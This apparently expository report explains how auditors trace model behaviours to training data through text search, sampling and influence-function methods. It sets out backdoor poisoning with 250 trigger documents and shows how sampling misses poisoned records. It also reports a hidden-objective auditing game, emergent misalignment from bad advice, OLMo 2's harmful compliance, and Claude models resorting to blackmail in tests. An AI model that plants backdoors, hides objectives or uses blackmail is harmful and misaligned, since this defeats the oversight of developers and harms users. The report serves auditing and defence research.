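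That is about a hundred times what chance would produce, so text matching helps to find influential documents, but it misses most of those at the top of the influence ranking. Similarity also produces false leads. For a question about opening locked doors, the third most similar document was about Scrum, a method of managing software projects, and ranked 9,772nd for influence.

Part of the disagreement may come from errors in the influence scores, which are estimates. With a cruder way of calculating them, the overlap fell to 1%, so it may rise as methods improve. Anders and colleagues did not remove documents and retrain the model to test which ranking was right. They suggest using similarity to pick candidates and influence scores to re-rank them, mainly because influence scores take so much computation. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 graphics processors.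 At that rate, scoring the 3.2 billion documents that OLMoTrace searches would take more than three and a half years.

The matching text can also be outside the part of an answer that an auditor wants to explain. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used OLMoTrace to study a model's moral judgements in several languages. Of the tokens that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning before it answered, 12% were in its explanation and about 1% were in the judgement itself.

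An index doesn't show how the developer used a record either. The model may have trained on a document once, eight times or not at all, and may have done so only after the behaviour first appeared. In *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026) propose logging these events during training. Their system records each item's role and when it was used, and publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the log so that anyone can detect later changes. They tested it on an image classifier and a medical model, both far smaller than a chatbot. A developer would have to install the system before training begins.

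### What exact search misses

The weakness of exact matching is clearest in computer code, where programmers can rename every variable without changing what a program does. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code altered in this way. OLMoTrace did well on passages of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On passages longer than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source near the top was 30 to 45 points out of 100 lower than another tool's. Each new name splits one long match into short pieces that many other programs also contain.

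Paraphrased prose causes the same problem. SoftMatcha 2 finds some paraphrases but compares word by word, so it does not recognise "U.S." and "United States" as equivalent. Neither tool would match a news report to a retelling that uses new sentences in a different order.

Exact search misses translated text unless the auditor searches in each language. Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the Apertus data for chemical terms and found that some rare ones closely tied to chemical weapons were common outside English, where an English-only search would have missed them.

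A text index can find an image only if the surrounding text identifies it. Investigators instead compare digital fingerprints of images, as they do with child abuse material.

A developer that indexes its data before training cannot include rollouts, because the model generates them during training. The developer can search them later only if it keeps the text, as OpenAI did when it looked for creature words.

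Long lists of search terms create the opposite problem, too many matches. A list of 592 offensive English terms produced about 1.2 billion hits in the Apertus data. Many of the most common matches were general words that also appear in harmless writing, and Altemir Mariñas and colleagues note that removing all text containing them would badly damage the model. They add that Apertus does well on tests for toxic language despite these counts. The number of hits is therefore a poor measure of how much harmful text a dataset contains, let alone of how the model will behave.

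### The 250-document poisoning study

Search is least useful when the auditor does not know which words to look for. This happens with data poisoning, because whoever planted the records chose their wording and wants the records to stay hidden.

Earlier studies assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. They also trained versions of the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount. The datasets ranged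 from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset and trained every combination three times, for 72 models in all. The documents were meant to make the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in the prompt and behave normally otherwise.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet 250 documents, or 0.00016% of its training tokens, were still enough.

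Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued training an existing model to test a different hidden behaviour, switching from English to German. Further training on clean text slowly weakened that behaviour. The number of poisoned records, rather than their share, also mattered most in post-training, where the team taught Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger phrase was present.

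Anthropic stresses that the pretraining experiments used simple hidden behaviours with little potential for harm. The largest model was also small compared with commercial chatbots, so 250 may not be the right number for those. But the trend gives little reason to expect that dilution in a bigger dataset will solve the problem.

### What a random sample can find

An auditor who draws documents at random from the largest of these datasets has very little chance of finding a poisoned one. Let *p* be the share of documents that are poisoned and *n* the number drawn. Each document is clean with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them are clean with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of drawing at least one poisoned document is

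1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If each document has 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens make 260 million documents. With 250 of them poisoned, *p* is slightly less than one in a million. A sample of 4,000 has about a 0.4% chance of containing one. To raise the chance to 95%, the auditor would need to sample about 3.1 million documents. At a minute each, reading them would take one person 26 years of full-time work, and the reader would still have to recognise the poisoned document.

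The same sum for other sizes shows how the problem grows, if 250 documents are still enough for a model as large as Olmo 3:

| Training text | Documents of 1,000 tokens | Chance that a sample of 4,000 includes a poisoned one | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600-million-parameter model in the study (12 billion tokens) | 12 million | 8% | 144,000 |
| 13-billion-parameter model in the study (260 billion tokens) | 260 million | 0.4% | 3.1 million |
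| Olmo 3 (5.9 trillion tokens) | 5.9 billion | 0.02% | 71 million |

In every row, the auditor needs to sample about 1.2% of the documents, so the auditor's work grows in proportion to the dataset while the attacker's stays the same.

China's government also uses a sample of 4,000. The current national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025 and covers generative AI services offered to the public. For each type of data, such as text or images, an assessor manually checks at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96% must pass. Keyword lists or classifiers then check at least 10% of all the data, and 98% must pass. These numbers appear in an appendix of assessment methods marked "for reference", so they are less binding than the main text, which requires developers to filter all their training data but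 sets no sample size for checking the result.

The items are supposed to be free of "illegal and unhealthy" content, which covers 29 kinds of risk, including incitement to subvert the state, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy.

A sample of 4,000 items is enough to measure common faults. If 4% of a dataset is bad, the sample will usually give an estimate between 3.4% and 4.6%, whether the dataset has a million documents or a billion. A dataset with 5% bad items would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing the 96% test. A fault that affects one document in a thousand has a 98% chance of appearing in the sample at least once.

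A clean sample can leave many bad records undetected. If an assessor finds nothing wrong in 4,000 items, the true rate of bad items is probably below 0.075%, but in a dataset of 260 million documents that still allows for about 195,000 bad ones. A sample of this size could therefore easily miss the 250 poisoned documents.

The automated check is large enough to include some poisoned documents, since 10% of the dataset would contain about 25 of the 250. However, keyword lists and classifiers built to find prohibited content will flag a poisoned document only if it contains such content. The main text of the Standardization Administration of China's standard separately tells developers to inspect the model regularly for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours like the ones in the poisoning study. These inspections don't depend on finding the poisoned records.

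Sampling works better on smaller collections, such as the Norvane chatbot's example answers, so it helps to sample each source (a website, a supplier or an open dataset) separately. The Chinese standard requires this before and after collection. Suppose all 250 poisoned documents came from one website with 10,000 pages. A sample of 200 pages from that site would have a 99% chance of including at least one. But the standard requires rejecting a source only if more than 5% of its content is prohibited, and the poisoned pages would be 2.5% of this one. The site would pass unless the assessor investigated the odd pages. If the attacker had instead spread the documents over 250 websites, checking each source would help very little.

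## How the influence of a record on a behaviour is calculated

An auditor who finds suspicious records by searching still does not know whether they changed the model. Training-data attribution estimates this by giving each record an influence score. Most of the many ways to calculate the score approximate an experiment that would take far too long to run for every record.

### Leave-one-out retraining

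In that experiment, the developer trains the same model twice, once on all the records and once on all but one, and compares the results. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, write the influence of a record *z* as

influence of *z* = *m*(model trained on all records) − *m*(model trained on all records except *z*)

Here *m* is whatever the auditor wants to measure, such as how often the chatbot recommends the fictional Norvane kettles. If it recommends them in 90% of answers when trained with the record and 88% when trained without it, the record's influence is 2 percentage points.

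The experiment needs a new training run for every record. Training the larger Olmo 3 model took 47 days, so testing a million documents would take almost 129,000 years on the same machines. Retraining takes a lot of computing time even for research models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models learn grammar, involved training 275 models, nearly all of them to check its influence scores. These runs took about 5,700 hours on H100 graphics processors, while calculating the scores took 190 hours on a less powerful type of processor.

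Removing one record at a time also misses records that matter only as a group, such as the copies of the sentence about the Space Needle. In principle, the developer could train on every possible combination of records and average each record's effect to get its Shapley value. Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, note that the number of training runs doubles with every record added. Thirty records would need more than a billion runs.

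Even with unlimited computing power, random variation between training runs would make a record's influence hard to measure. Training starts from random weights and takes the records in random order, so two runs on identical data produce different models. When Nautiyal trained a small model by reinforcement learning three times with the same settings, the behaviour under study scored 1.0, 0.4 and 0.7 on the same scale. If the rate of Norvane recommendations typically varies by 3 percentage points between runs, and one planted answer adds 0.1 points, the developer would need about 7,200 runs with the answer and as many without it to detect the difference reliably.

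Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that attribution should predict how removing a record changes the whole spread of results across training runs. In their small curve-fitting task, removing one record moved the average prediction the most. Removing another moved the average only modestly but made predictions vary much more from run to run, which a comparison of averages would have missed. An auditor who has only one trained model faces a related problem. *f-INE* (2025) warns that records with low influence in one run may matter in the next.

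### The influence function

The influence function estimates the effect of removing a record without any retraining. It comes from statistics, and researchers adapted it to neural networks in 2017. The derivation needs a few symbols:

- θ (theta) stands for all the model's weights, and θ* for their values at the end of training.
- *N* is the number of training records.
- The loss on a text is a number for how badly the model predicts it. The lower the loss, the more likely the model is to write that text.
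- *r* is the gradient of the loss on record *z*. A gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives how fast the loss rises as that weight increases.
- *g* is the gradient of the loss on the behaviour, for example on the sentence "I recommend Norvane".
- *H*, the Hessian, is a table of how the gradient of the average training loss changes as the weights change. It describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction.

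The derivation then takes four steps:

1. Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible. At the lowest point, the gradient of the average loss is zero.
2. Now count record *z* slightly less, by subtracting a small amount ε (epsilon) times its loss from the average. Setting ε to 1/*N* removes the record completely. The lowest point moves to where the gradient of the average loss equals ε*r*.
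3. Moving the weights by a small step Δ (delta) away from θ* changes the gradient of the average loss by about *H*Δ. The new lowest point is therefore where *H*Δ = ε*r*, which gives Δ = ε*H*⁻¹*r*. *H*⁻¹ is the inverse of *H*, the table that undoes multiplication by *H*.
4. That step changes the loss on the behaviour by about *g* · Δ, where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results.

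Since ε is the same for every record, it does not affect the ranking, and the influence score is

score(*z*) = *g* · *H*⁻¹*r*

A positive score means that the model would be worse at producing the behaviour without the record, and a negative score means that it would be better. The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training data. If the average loss rises steeply when a weight changes, the other records constrain that weight, and one record can barely move it. If the loss is almost flat, the same push moves the weight much further.

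Real training does not meet the assumption in step 1. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) explain in *Under the Influence* that developers rarely train a neural network until its loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, so *H* may have no usable inverse. Researchers usually fix this by damping, which adds a small constant to the curvature in every direction, but the result then estimates something slightly different from leave-one-out retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues partly defend influence functions by showing that, under certain conditions, they approximate what a calculation through the whole training run would give, even if the loss has no single lowest point.

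The formula also needs a gradient for the behaviour, but "gives harmful advice" is not a fixed sentence whose gradient can be calculated directly. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) collect ten answers to each of 44 questions and have another model score them. They subtract each question's average score from its answers' scores, so that answers above and below average count in opposite directions, and weight each answer's gradient by the result. The combined gradient reflects what separates harmful answers from harmless ones, while features they share, such as being in English, largely cancel out.

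### EK-FAC

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 7 billion rows and 7 billion columns. Storing it at four bytes per entry would take about 200 million terabytes. Inverting it would be harder still, because the work grows with the cube of the number of weights, as *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) points out. EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, replaces the Hessian with something far smaller:

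1. It uses a simplified Hessian, called the Gauss–Newton Hessian, which treats the model's output as if it changed in a straight line with the weights. This version never curves downwards, so a little damping is enough to make it invertible.
2. It ignores interactions between different weight matrices, the tables of weights that make up the model's layers. What remains is one block of the Hessian for each matrix.
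3. It replaces each block with two much smaller tables. For a matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the block would have about 281 trillion entries. One small table describes how the inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at the outputs. Together they have about 34 million entries. Multiplying every entry of one by every entry of the other, an operation called the Kronecker product, approximates the full block, and the program only has to invert the small tables.
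4. It corrects the curvature. The small tables give a set of directions and a rough curvature for each. EK-FAC keeps the directions but measures the curvature along them from the training records, which takes another pass through the data.

K-FAC, an older method, stops after step 3. Sindlinger and colleagues tried both methods, found no clear benefit from the correction, and used K-FAC for their main experiments. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that researchers have used approximations like these to apply influence functions to language models with 52 billion weights.

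### Gradient similarity

A shortcut leaves out the Hessian and compares *g* with *r* directly. When the model trains on a record, its weights move in the direction that reduces the loss on that record. If the behaviour's gradient points the same way, this movement also makes the behaviour more likely.

TracIn makes this comparison at several checkpoints and adds up the results. A gradient has as many entries as the model has weights, so TRAK multiplies each one by a table of random numbers, which shrinks it to a few thousand entries while roughly preserving the dot products. It then applies a curvature correction to the compressed gradients and can average the scores over several trained models. TrackStar also compresses gradients and corrects for curvature, and it scales each gradient to the same length so that records with unusually large gradients do not dominate the scores.

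Other methods follow the training run. MAGIC saves the state of training during the run, then works backwards from the behaviour through every step to calculate how the behaviour depended on each record. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes that the exact calculation needs a separate backward pass through the whole run for every behaviour. SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

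### A two-parameter example

An example model has only two weights. The behaviour's gradient is (1, 2), record A's is (2, 1) and record B's is (10, −2). Cosine similarity is the dot product of two gradients divided by the lengths of both, so it compares only their directions. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The influence function also uses the curvature of the average loss, which in this example is 4 along the first weight and 1 along the second.

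| | Record A | Record B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1×2 + 2×1 = 4 | 1×10 + 2×(−2) = 6 | B |
| Cosine similarity | 4 ÷ (2.24 × 2.24) = 0.80 | 6 ÷ (2.24 × 10.20) = 0.26 | A |
| Influence function | 1×2÷4 + 2×1÷1 = 2.5 | 1×10÷4 + 2×(−2)÷1 = −1.5 | A |

The dot product is higher for B because B's gradient is more than four times as long as A's. Cosine similarity ignores length and is higher for A, whose gradient points in nearly the same direction as the behaviour's. The influence function also ranks A first, but it gives B a negative score, so removing B should strengthen the behaviour. B mostly affects the first weight, which the other records keep from changing much, and its smaller effect on the second weight weakens the behaviour.

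An auditor deciding which record to remove, or a court deciding which author to compensate, would get different answers from the same data depending on how influence is calculated. Scaling gradients to the same length does not solve this problem. When Sindlinger and colleagues did so, 22% of the sentences ranked in the top ten for facts were fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They think scaling gave too much weight to a single name in a very short text.

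### Activation-based attribution

A different approach compares the model's internal state while it reads text. At each layer, the model represents every token as a list of numbers called activations, and many behaviours seem to correspond to directions in these lists. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, use this to find the preference pairs responsible for a change in behaviour. They need two checkpoints, one from before the model trained on the pairs and one from after. The procedure has five steps:

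1. Find prompts that the two checkpoints answer differently, for example where only the later one complies with a harmful request.
2. Feed both answers to the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over the tokens of each answer. Subtract the average for the old answer from the average for the new one. The difference is the direction in which the behaviour changed.
3. Average this direction over many prompts. Xiao and Aranguri used 150.
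4. Do the same for each preference pair, subtracting the rejected answer's activations from the preferred answer's. This is the direction in which the pair pushes the model.
5. Rank the pairs by the cosine similarity between their direction and the behaviour's.

The layer was chosen by adding the behaviour's direction to the earlier checkpoint's activations and finding the layer where this best produced the behaviour. Adding the direction strongly enough at that layer raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to 29% on the type of prompt being studied.

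This method suits preference pairs because it compares the two answers directly. Gradient methods can handle them too, but they need the gradient of a loss that depends on both answers. For comparison, Xiao and Aranguri adapted a gradient method called LESS, which uses compressed gradients. Ranking all 378,341 pairs in OLMo 2's preference data took 128 hours on an H100 processor with LESS and 12 hours with activations. The activation score has a weaker basis in theory, since it measures resemblance and does not predict what removing a pair would do. However, retraining OLMo 2 with the top-ranked pairs removed or reversed reduced the harmful behaviour, which is evidence that the method finds causes.

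### What each method needs from the developer

All these methods need the records, but their other requirements differ. The optimiser state in the table is a set of running averages that the training program keeps for each weight and uses to decide how much to change it.

| Method | Weights | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Text matching | None | None |
| K-FAC and EK-FAC | Final | None |
| TrackStar | Final | Optimiser state |
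| TRAK | Final, ideally from several runs | Computing power for the extra runs |
| TracIn and SOURCE | Several checkpoints | None |
| Activation-based attribution | Checkpoints before and after preference training | Examples of the behaviour |
| MAGIC | Starting weights | Training code, record order and optimiser state, to repeat the run exactly |
| Leave-one-out retraining | Starting weights | Training code and computing power for every run |

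An auditor's options therefore depend on what the developer kept. If only the final weights survive, an auditor cannot apply TracIn or SOURCE to the original training run. Quirke and colleagues make the same point about models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers publish only the final weights. They recommend using the method closest to MAGIC that the available time and computing power allow.

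Developers can also prepare for attribution during training. The method in *Traceprop* (2026) saves a compressed gradient for each record while the program is already calculating gradients. Like the logging system Chen and colleagues proposed, it only helps if the developer installs it beforehand.

### What it costs on pretraining data

Gradient methods have to run the model forwards and backwards over every record they score, which for a complete pretraining set takes roughly as much computing as training on it once. According to *Traceprop*, preparing for attribution after training usually takes one or two extra passes over the data. A program can then reuse the saved gradients for other behaviours. At 8,192 numbers per document and two bytes per number, the gradients for the 3.2 billion documents behind the larger OLMo 2 model would take up about 52 terabytes, so computing is a bigger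 obstacle than storage.

The size of the model has become less of a barrier. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, ran several gradient methods, including EK-FAC, on models with up to 110 billion weights using four graphics processors. This is possible partly because the software can store input activations and output gradients separately instead of the full gradient. For a passage of 512 tokens and a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and outputs, this takes a quarter of the space. For passages longer than 2,048 tokens, the full gradient takes less space, so the software chooses between the two forms by estimating the work each involves. On average it was 3.2 times as fast as the best competing software. However, each speed test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, and Olmo 3's pretraining text is about 22 million times as long as that.

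Researchers who study pretraining therefore use smaller models or score only part of the text. Sindlinger and colleagues trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Olmo 3's total, and scored a sample of about 5 million sentences. They estimate that repeating all their reported experiments, including the training, would take about 730 hours on graphics processors.

In *STRIDE*, Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026) avoid computing gradients for individual records. Their method assigns the training records to overlapping groups, 1,000 of them in the largest experiment, and learns a small adjustment to the model's activations that imitates the effect of training on each group. It applies all these adjustments to a new question and works out which records best explain the pattern of changes, assuming that only a few matter. They report that this was more than 12 times as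 fast as the strongest rival methods and predicted the results of retraining better. The largest experiment covered about 11.4 million examples, and the largest model had 1.38 billion weights. The method learns the adjustments from the text in each group rather than from models retrained on it, so its results depend on how well the adjustments imitate retraining.

### How methods are scored against retraining

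The standard test of an influence method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, train a new model on each and measure the behaviour in each model. They predict the behaviour for each subset by adding up the influence scores of its records. The linear datamodeling score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of the subsets, where 1 is a perfect match and guessing gives about 0.

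Quirke and colleagues applied this test to GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 400 retrained models and 50 test texts:

| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| MAGIC | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | 0.26 |
| TrackStar | 0.18 |

The methods' ranking closely follows how much computation they need. MAGIC's result shows that attribution can be very accurate, but only for someone who can repeat the training run. Predictions from methods that use only the final weights correlate weakly with the results of retraining. All of these scores come from continued training on a small dataset. Checking is much harder for pretraining because every subset of the data needs its own training run, so *GRASP* (2026) reports such a test on models with only 50 million weights.

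Some researchers remove the records with the highest scores, retrain once or a few times, and check whether the behaviour weakens. Paulo and colleagues repeated each test with 12 combinations of starting weights and record order, to keep random variation from distorting the result. In their tests, EK-FAC was only slightly better than cosine similarity between gradients, which is much faster to calculate.

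Other researchers create a behaviour whose source they know. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, trained a model on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same value, and tested whether attribution methods could find the documents that taught each one. With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found fewer than 10%, and the share found by EK-FAC fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's share to almost zero.

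They traced much of the problem to the loss. With the standard loss, a token's gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident about it. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 99%, the gradient is a hundredth as strong as under the alternative they tested, so the words that state a well-learned fact contribute little to the comparison. Averaging over a whole document dilutes them further. Changing the loss and counting only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised the success rate of plain gradient comparison from 1% to 100% in one experiment. In a separate retraining test on real facts, removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest reduced accuracy by 8% with the standard loss and 40% with the new one. These gains came from continued training on small, specially made datasets, so they may not carry over to pretraining.

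Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence methods on pretraining by training one model on the full data and another without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept only test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences contained the pattern or fact. For grammatical patterns, this share ranged from at most 30% for reflexives, as in "the boy hurt himself", to 86% for sentences such as "there are few cars". For facts it was at most 35%. K-FAC did best on grammar, TrackStar did best on facts, and plain gradient similarity did worst overall.

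Some of the apparent errors were reasonable, because a sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn reflexives without containing one. But for reflexives, BM25, the text-matching formula that OLMoTrace also uses, found the right sentences every time. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once and used an older design, so larger models may behave differently.

### Whether the methods agree

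Testing attribution methods against retraining takes too much computation for most models, so auditors may want to take agreement between methods as reassurance. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods from four families, based on gradients, the model's activations and attention patterns, the text representations of separate models, and word overlap. They trained seven models of up to 8 billion weights further on five datasets and scored 1,000 random documents for each combination of model and dataset.

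Methods in the same family usually organised the documents in similar ways, but their full rankings matched only moderately. The match was weak across families and negligible between gradients and text representations. This pattern held across model sizes and developers.

Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. Predictions were consistently right more than 75% of the time only within families. Between families, only word overlap and text representations exceeded 65%. The test is generous because it adjusts to each question separately, so even a method that ranks documents in exactly the reverse order counts as a perfect predictor. This may partly explain why gradient comparisons with and without the Hessian predicted each other well even though their full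 rankings hardly correlated.

These results weaken the case for Anders and colleagues' suggestion to pick the candidates by text matching, which needs little compute. Schoenegger and Roth advise that a substitute chosen to save compute should come from the same family as the method it replaces. They did not compare any of the methods with retraining, so the experiment shows how much the methods differ but not which is right. It also covered only continued training on relatively small datasets.

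They warn that people acting in bad faith could exploit the disagreement by choosing whichever method supports their claim. In the two-parameter example, someone who wanted to blame record B could use the dot product.

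## What investigators with access to the data have found

Influence scores are estimates and the methods often disagree, so the best evidence for where a behaviour came from is still a retraining test. Outsiders can run one only if the developer has published its data and checkpoints. Developers can run one on their own models, but they have sometimes stopped at a plausible explanation. Five investigations show the range:

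| Behaviour | Who investigated | What they could use | Did retraining confirm the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests | Outside researchers | Published preference pairs, weights and checkpoints | Yes |
| Models trained on bad advice became harmful in general | Researchers who trained the models themselves | Everything | Yes, though they knew the source in advance |
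| A Claude model had a hidden objective | Teams in a game that Anthropic set up | Weights and training data for one team, only the model's answers for another | Not needed, because Anthropic had planted the objective |
| ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins | OpenAI staff | Rollouts, rewards and example answers | OpenAI reports no such test |
| Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests | Anthropic staff | Everything | Only in part: they added new records but did not remove the suspected ones |

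### Harmful answers in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri worked at the California Institute of Technology and the AI company Goodfire, so they had access only to what the Allen Institute had published about OLMo 2, including its preference pairs and the checkpoints from before and after training on those pairs.

The investigators started with a random sample of real user prompts rather than a known fault. They used the model's activations to work out how preference training had changed its answer to each prompt, and did the same for a random sample of preference pairs. They then scored how well every prompt matched every pair, had a program group the prompts and pairs with similar scores, and read the groups.

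Some groups showed harmless habits. After preference training, the model used bold type about six times as often, and its replies to short greetings grew from about 20 tokens to 34. Another group contained harmful requests that the earlier checkpoint had refused and the later one answered. Xiao and Aranguri traced part of this to an unplanned behaviour in which the model refused a harmful request made alone but sometimes complied when the request came with an unrelated, harmless instruction. Safety tests usually pose harmful requests alone, so they would miss this behaviour.

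To measure the lapse, Xiao and Aranguri collected 100 answers to each of 120 such prompts and had another language model judge them. The judge agreed with a human on 90.6% of 500 sampled answers. The earlier checkpoint almost never complied, while the later one complied 7.6% of the time. The rate was 25% in the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2.

Each of the highest-ranked pairs contained a harmful request, a preferred answer that complied and a rejected answer that refused. The Allen Institute had collected answers from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The best-graded answer became the preferred one, and one picked at random from the rest became the rejected one. For some harmful requests, this process labelled the wrong answer as better.

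Xiao and Aranguri then retrained the model from the earlier checkpoint, either without the suspect pairs or with their labels switched so that refusing became the preferred answer. They compared their activation method with the gradient method LESS and with a language model that rated how toxic each answer was. The table shows how often the retrained models complied, against 7.6% for the original:

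| Pairs ranked by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 switched | Cost of ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 5.1% | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.7% | $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.8% | 3.1% | 5.8% | 2.5% | $320 |
| Toxicity rating | 3.5% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 3.7% | $500 |
| Random choice | 6.8% | 8.2% | 6.7% | 5.0% | None |

Removing the 30,000 pairs that the activation method ranked highest, about 8% of the data, cut the rate by 63%. Switching their labels cut it by 78%. Removing random pairs made little difference, so the highest-ranked pairs were a cause of the lapse.

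The finer comparisons in the table are less reliable. The models retrained without random pairs ranged from 6.7% to 8.2%, so a gap of about a point between two methods means little. Switching the labels of 30,000 random pairs also reduced the rate, to 5.0%, perhaps because so many wrong labels weaken preference training as a whole. Part of the 78% may therefore not depend on which pairs the method chose. Switching labels also lowered the model's score on a maths test from 72.5% to about 68%, whereas removing pairs left it unchanged.

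The activation method was the weakest of the three when the team removed only 3,000 pairs. An auditor who had to identify a few thousand records would have done better with the toxicity rating, if they already suspected that toxic answers were the problem. The activation method was much cheaper. Xiao and Aranguri ran it on a single consumer graphics card in 36 hours for about $10, not counting retraining.

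Xiao and Aranguri also looked for the models that had written the offending answers. With one version of their method, they identified GPT-4o, Gemma 2 27B and two versions of InternLM 2.5. Removing every pair containing an answer from any of these four cut the rate of the lapse by 85%, to 1.2%. But the four models had written the preferred answer in about 92,600 pairs, a quarter of the dataset, so this removed far more than the suspect records. With the toxicity rating, they identified four other models, and removing those models' answers cut the rate to 3.0%. They did not report a comparison run that removed four models at random. Their results are a good reason for a developer to check what each source model contributes, but poor grounds for blaming one of them.

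They later applied the same search to Olmo 3 and found that preference training had raised the rate of harmful answers to certain role-play requests from 39% to 70%. They confirmed the change by running the prompts through the checkpoints from before and after preference training, but did not report retraining the model to test which preference pairs were responsible. They note that Olmo is the only recent, competitive open model family that provides the data and checkpoints needed for such tests.

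### Which bad advice does the most damage

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, can start giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Training on harmless versions of the same examples has no comparable effect.

Paulo and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI trained a version of Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. Before this training, a judge model rated more than 95% of its answers to 44 test questions as acceptable. Afterwards, about 45% were misaligned. The team already knew which dataset was responsible and wanted to know whether all its records contributed equally to the change.

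The investigators removed a fifth of the examples (1,180) and retrained the model. Removing a random fifth barely changed the result. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores lowered the misalignment rate to about 40%, while removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Every example is bad advice, but the less influential ones seem to teach the bad behaviour less strongly, so removing them left examples that taught it more strongly on average.

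The scores therefore reflected real differences between records, but no small group of records caused the misalignment. The model trained without the worst fifth still gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. In another experiment, training on 5% of the data, about 300 examples, produced roughly the same misalignment as training on the full set, even when the team chose the examples at random. The rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on which 5% they chose.

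Paulo and colleagues tried WildGuard, a classifier that flags unsafe text. Removing the training examples it rated most harmful did not significantly change the misalignment rate. In a mixture of good and bad advice, WildGuard separated the two almost perfectly, but it was no better than influence scores at choosing which records to remove.

The team could not explain why some examples had more influence than others. They had a language model rate each example on five qualities, including how wrong it was and how confident it sounded. The most influential examples tended to be clearly wrong and overconfident, but the link was moderate, and choosing examples by these qualities changed the misalignment rate less than choosing them by influence. An auditor could likewise be able to show which records had the most effect but not why.

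Paulo and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 14 billion weights. All ten became misaligned, and in each case removing the most influential examples left a better-behaved model than removing the least influential. But the most influential examples differed between models. For bad advice about cars, the correlation between most models' rankings was between 0.3 and 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.85 for the same model trained twice. For career and educational advice, some correlations were negative. Filtering Olmo's training data with another model's scores had a smaller effect than filtering it with Olmo's own.

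This matters for auditors who cannot get the developer's weights. The regulator Dehghantanha and Homayoun describe, who has to use a stand-in model, might identify the right dataset but would often pick the wrong records within it.

### The auditing game

In 2025 Anthropic trained a Claude model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it, to test how much access helps auditors. Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the team that could only send prompts through an API and read the answers did not.

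The unsuccessful team lacked both the weights and the data, so this comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a later version of the game that helps separate their effects. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a single hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, asking for tips and breaking coding conventions. To win, the auditor, this time an AI agent, had to identify the motivation.

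According to Anthropic, tools for examining the model's internals let auditors win earlier versions of the game because the tools led them to the training data behind the model's habits. Auditors who used such tools without access to the data won less than 3% of the time.

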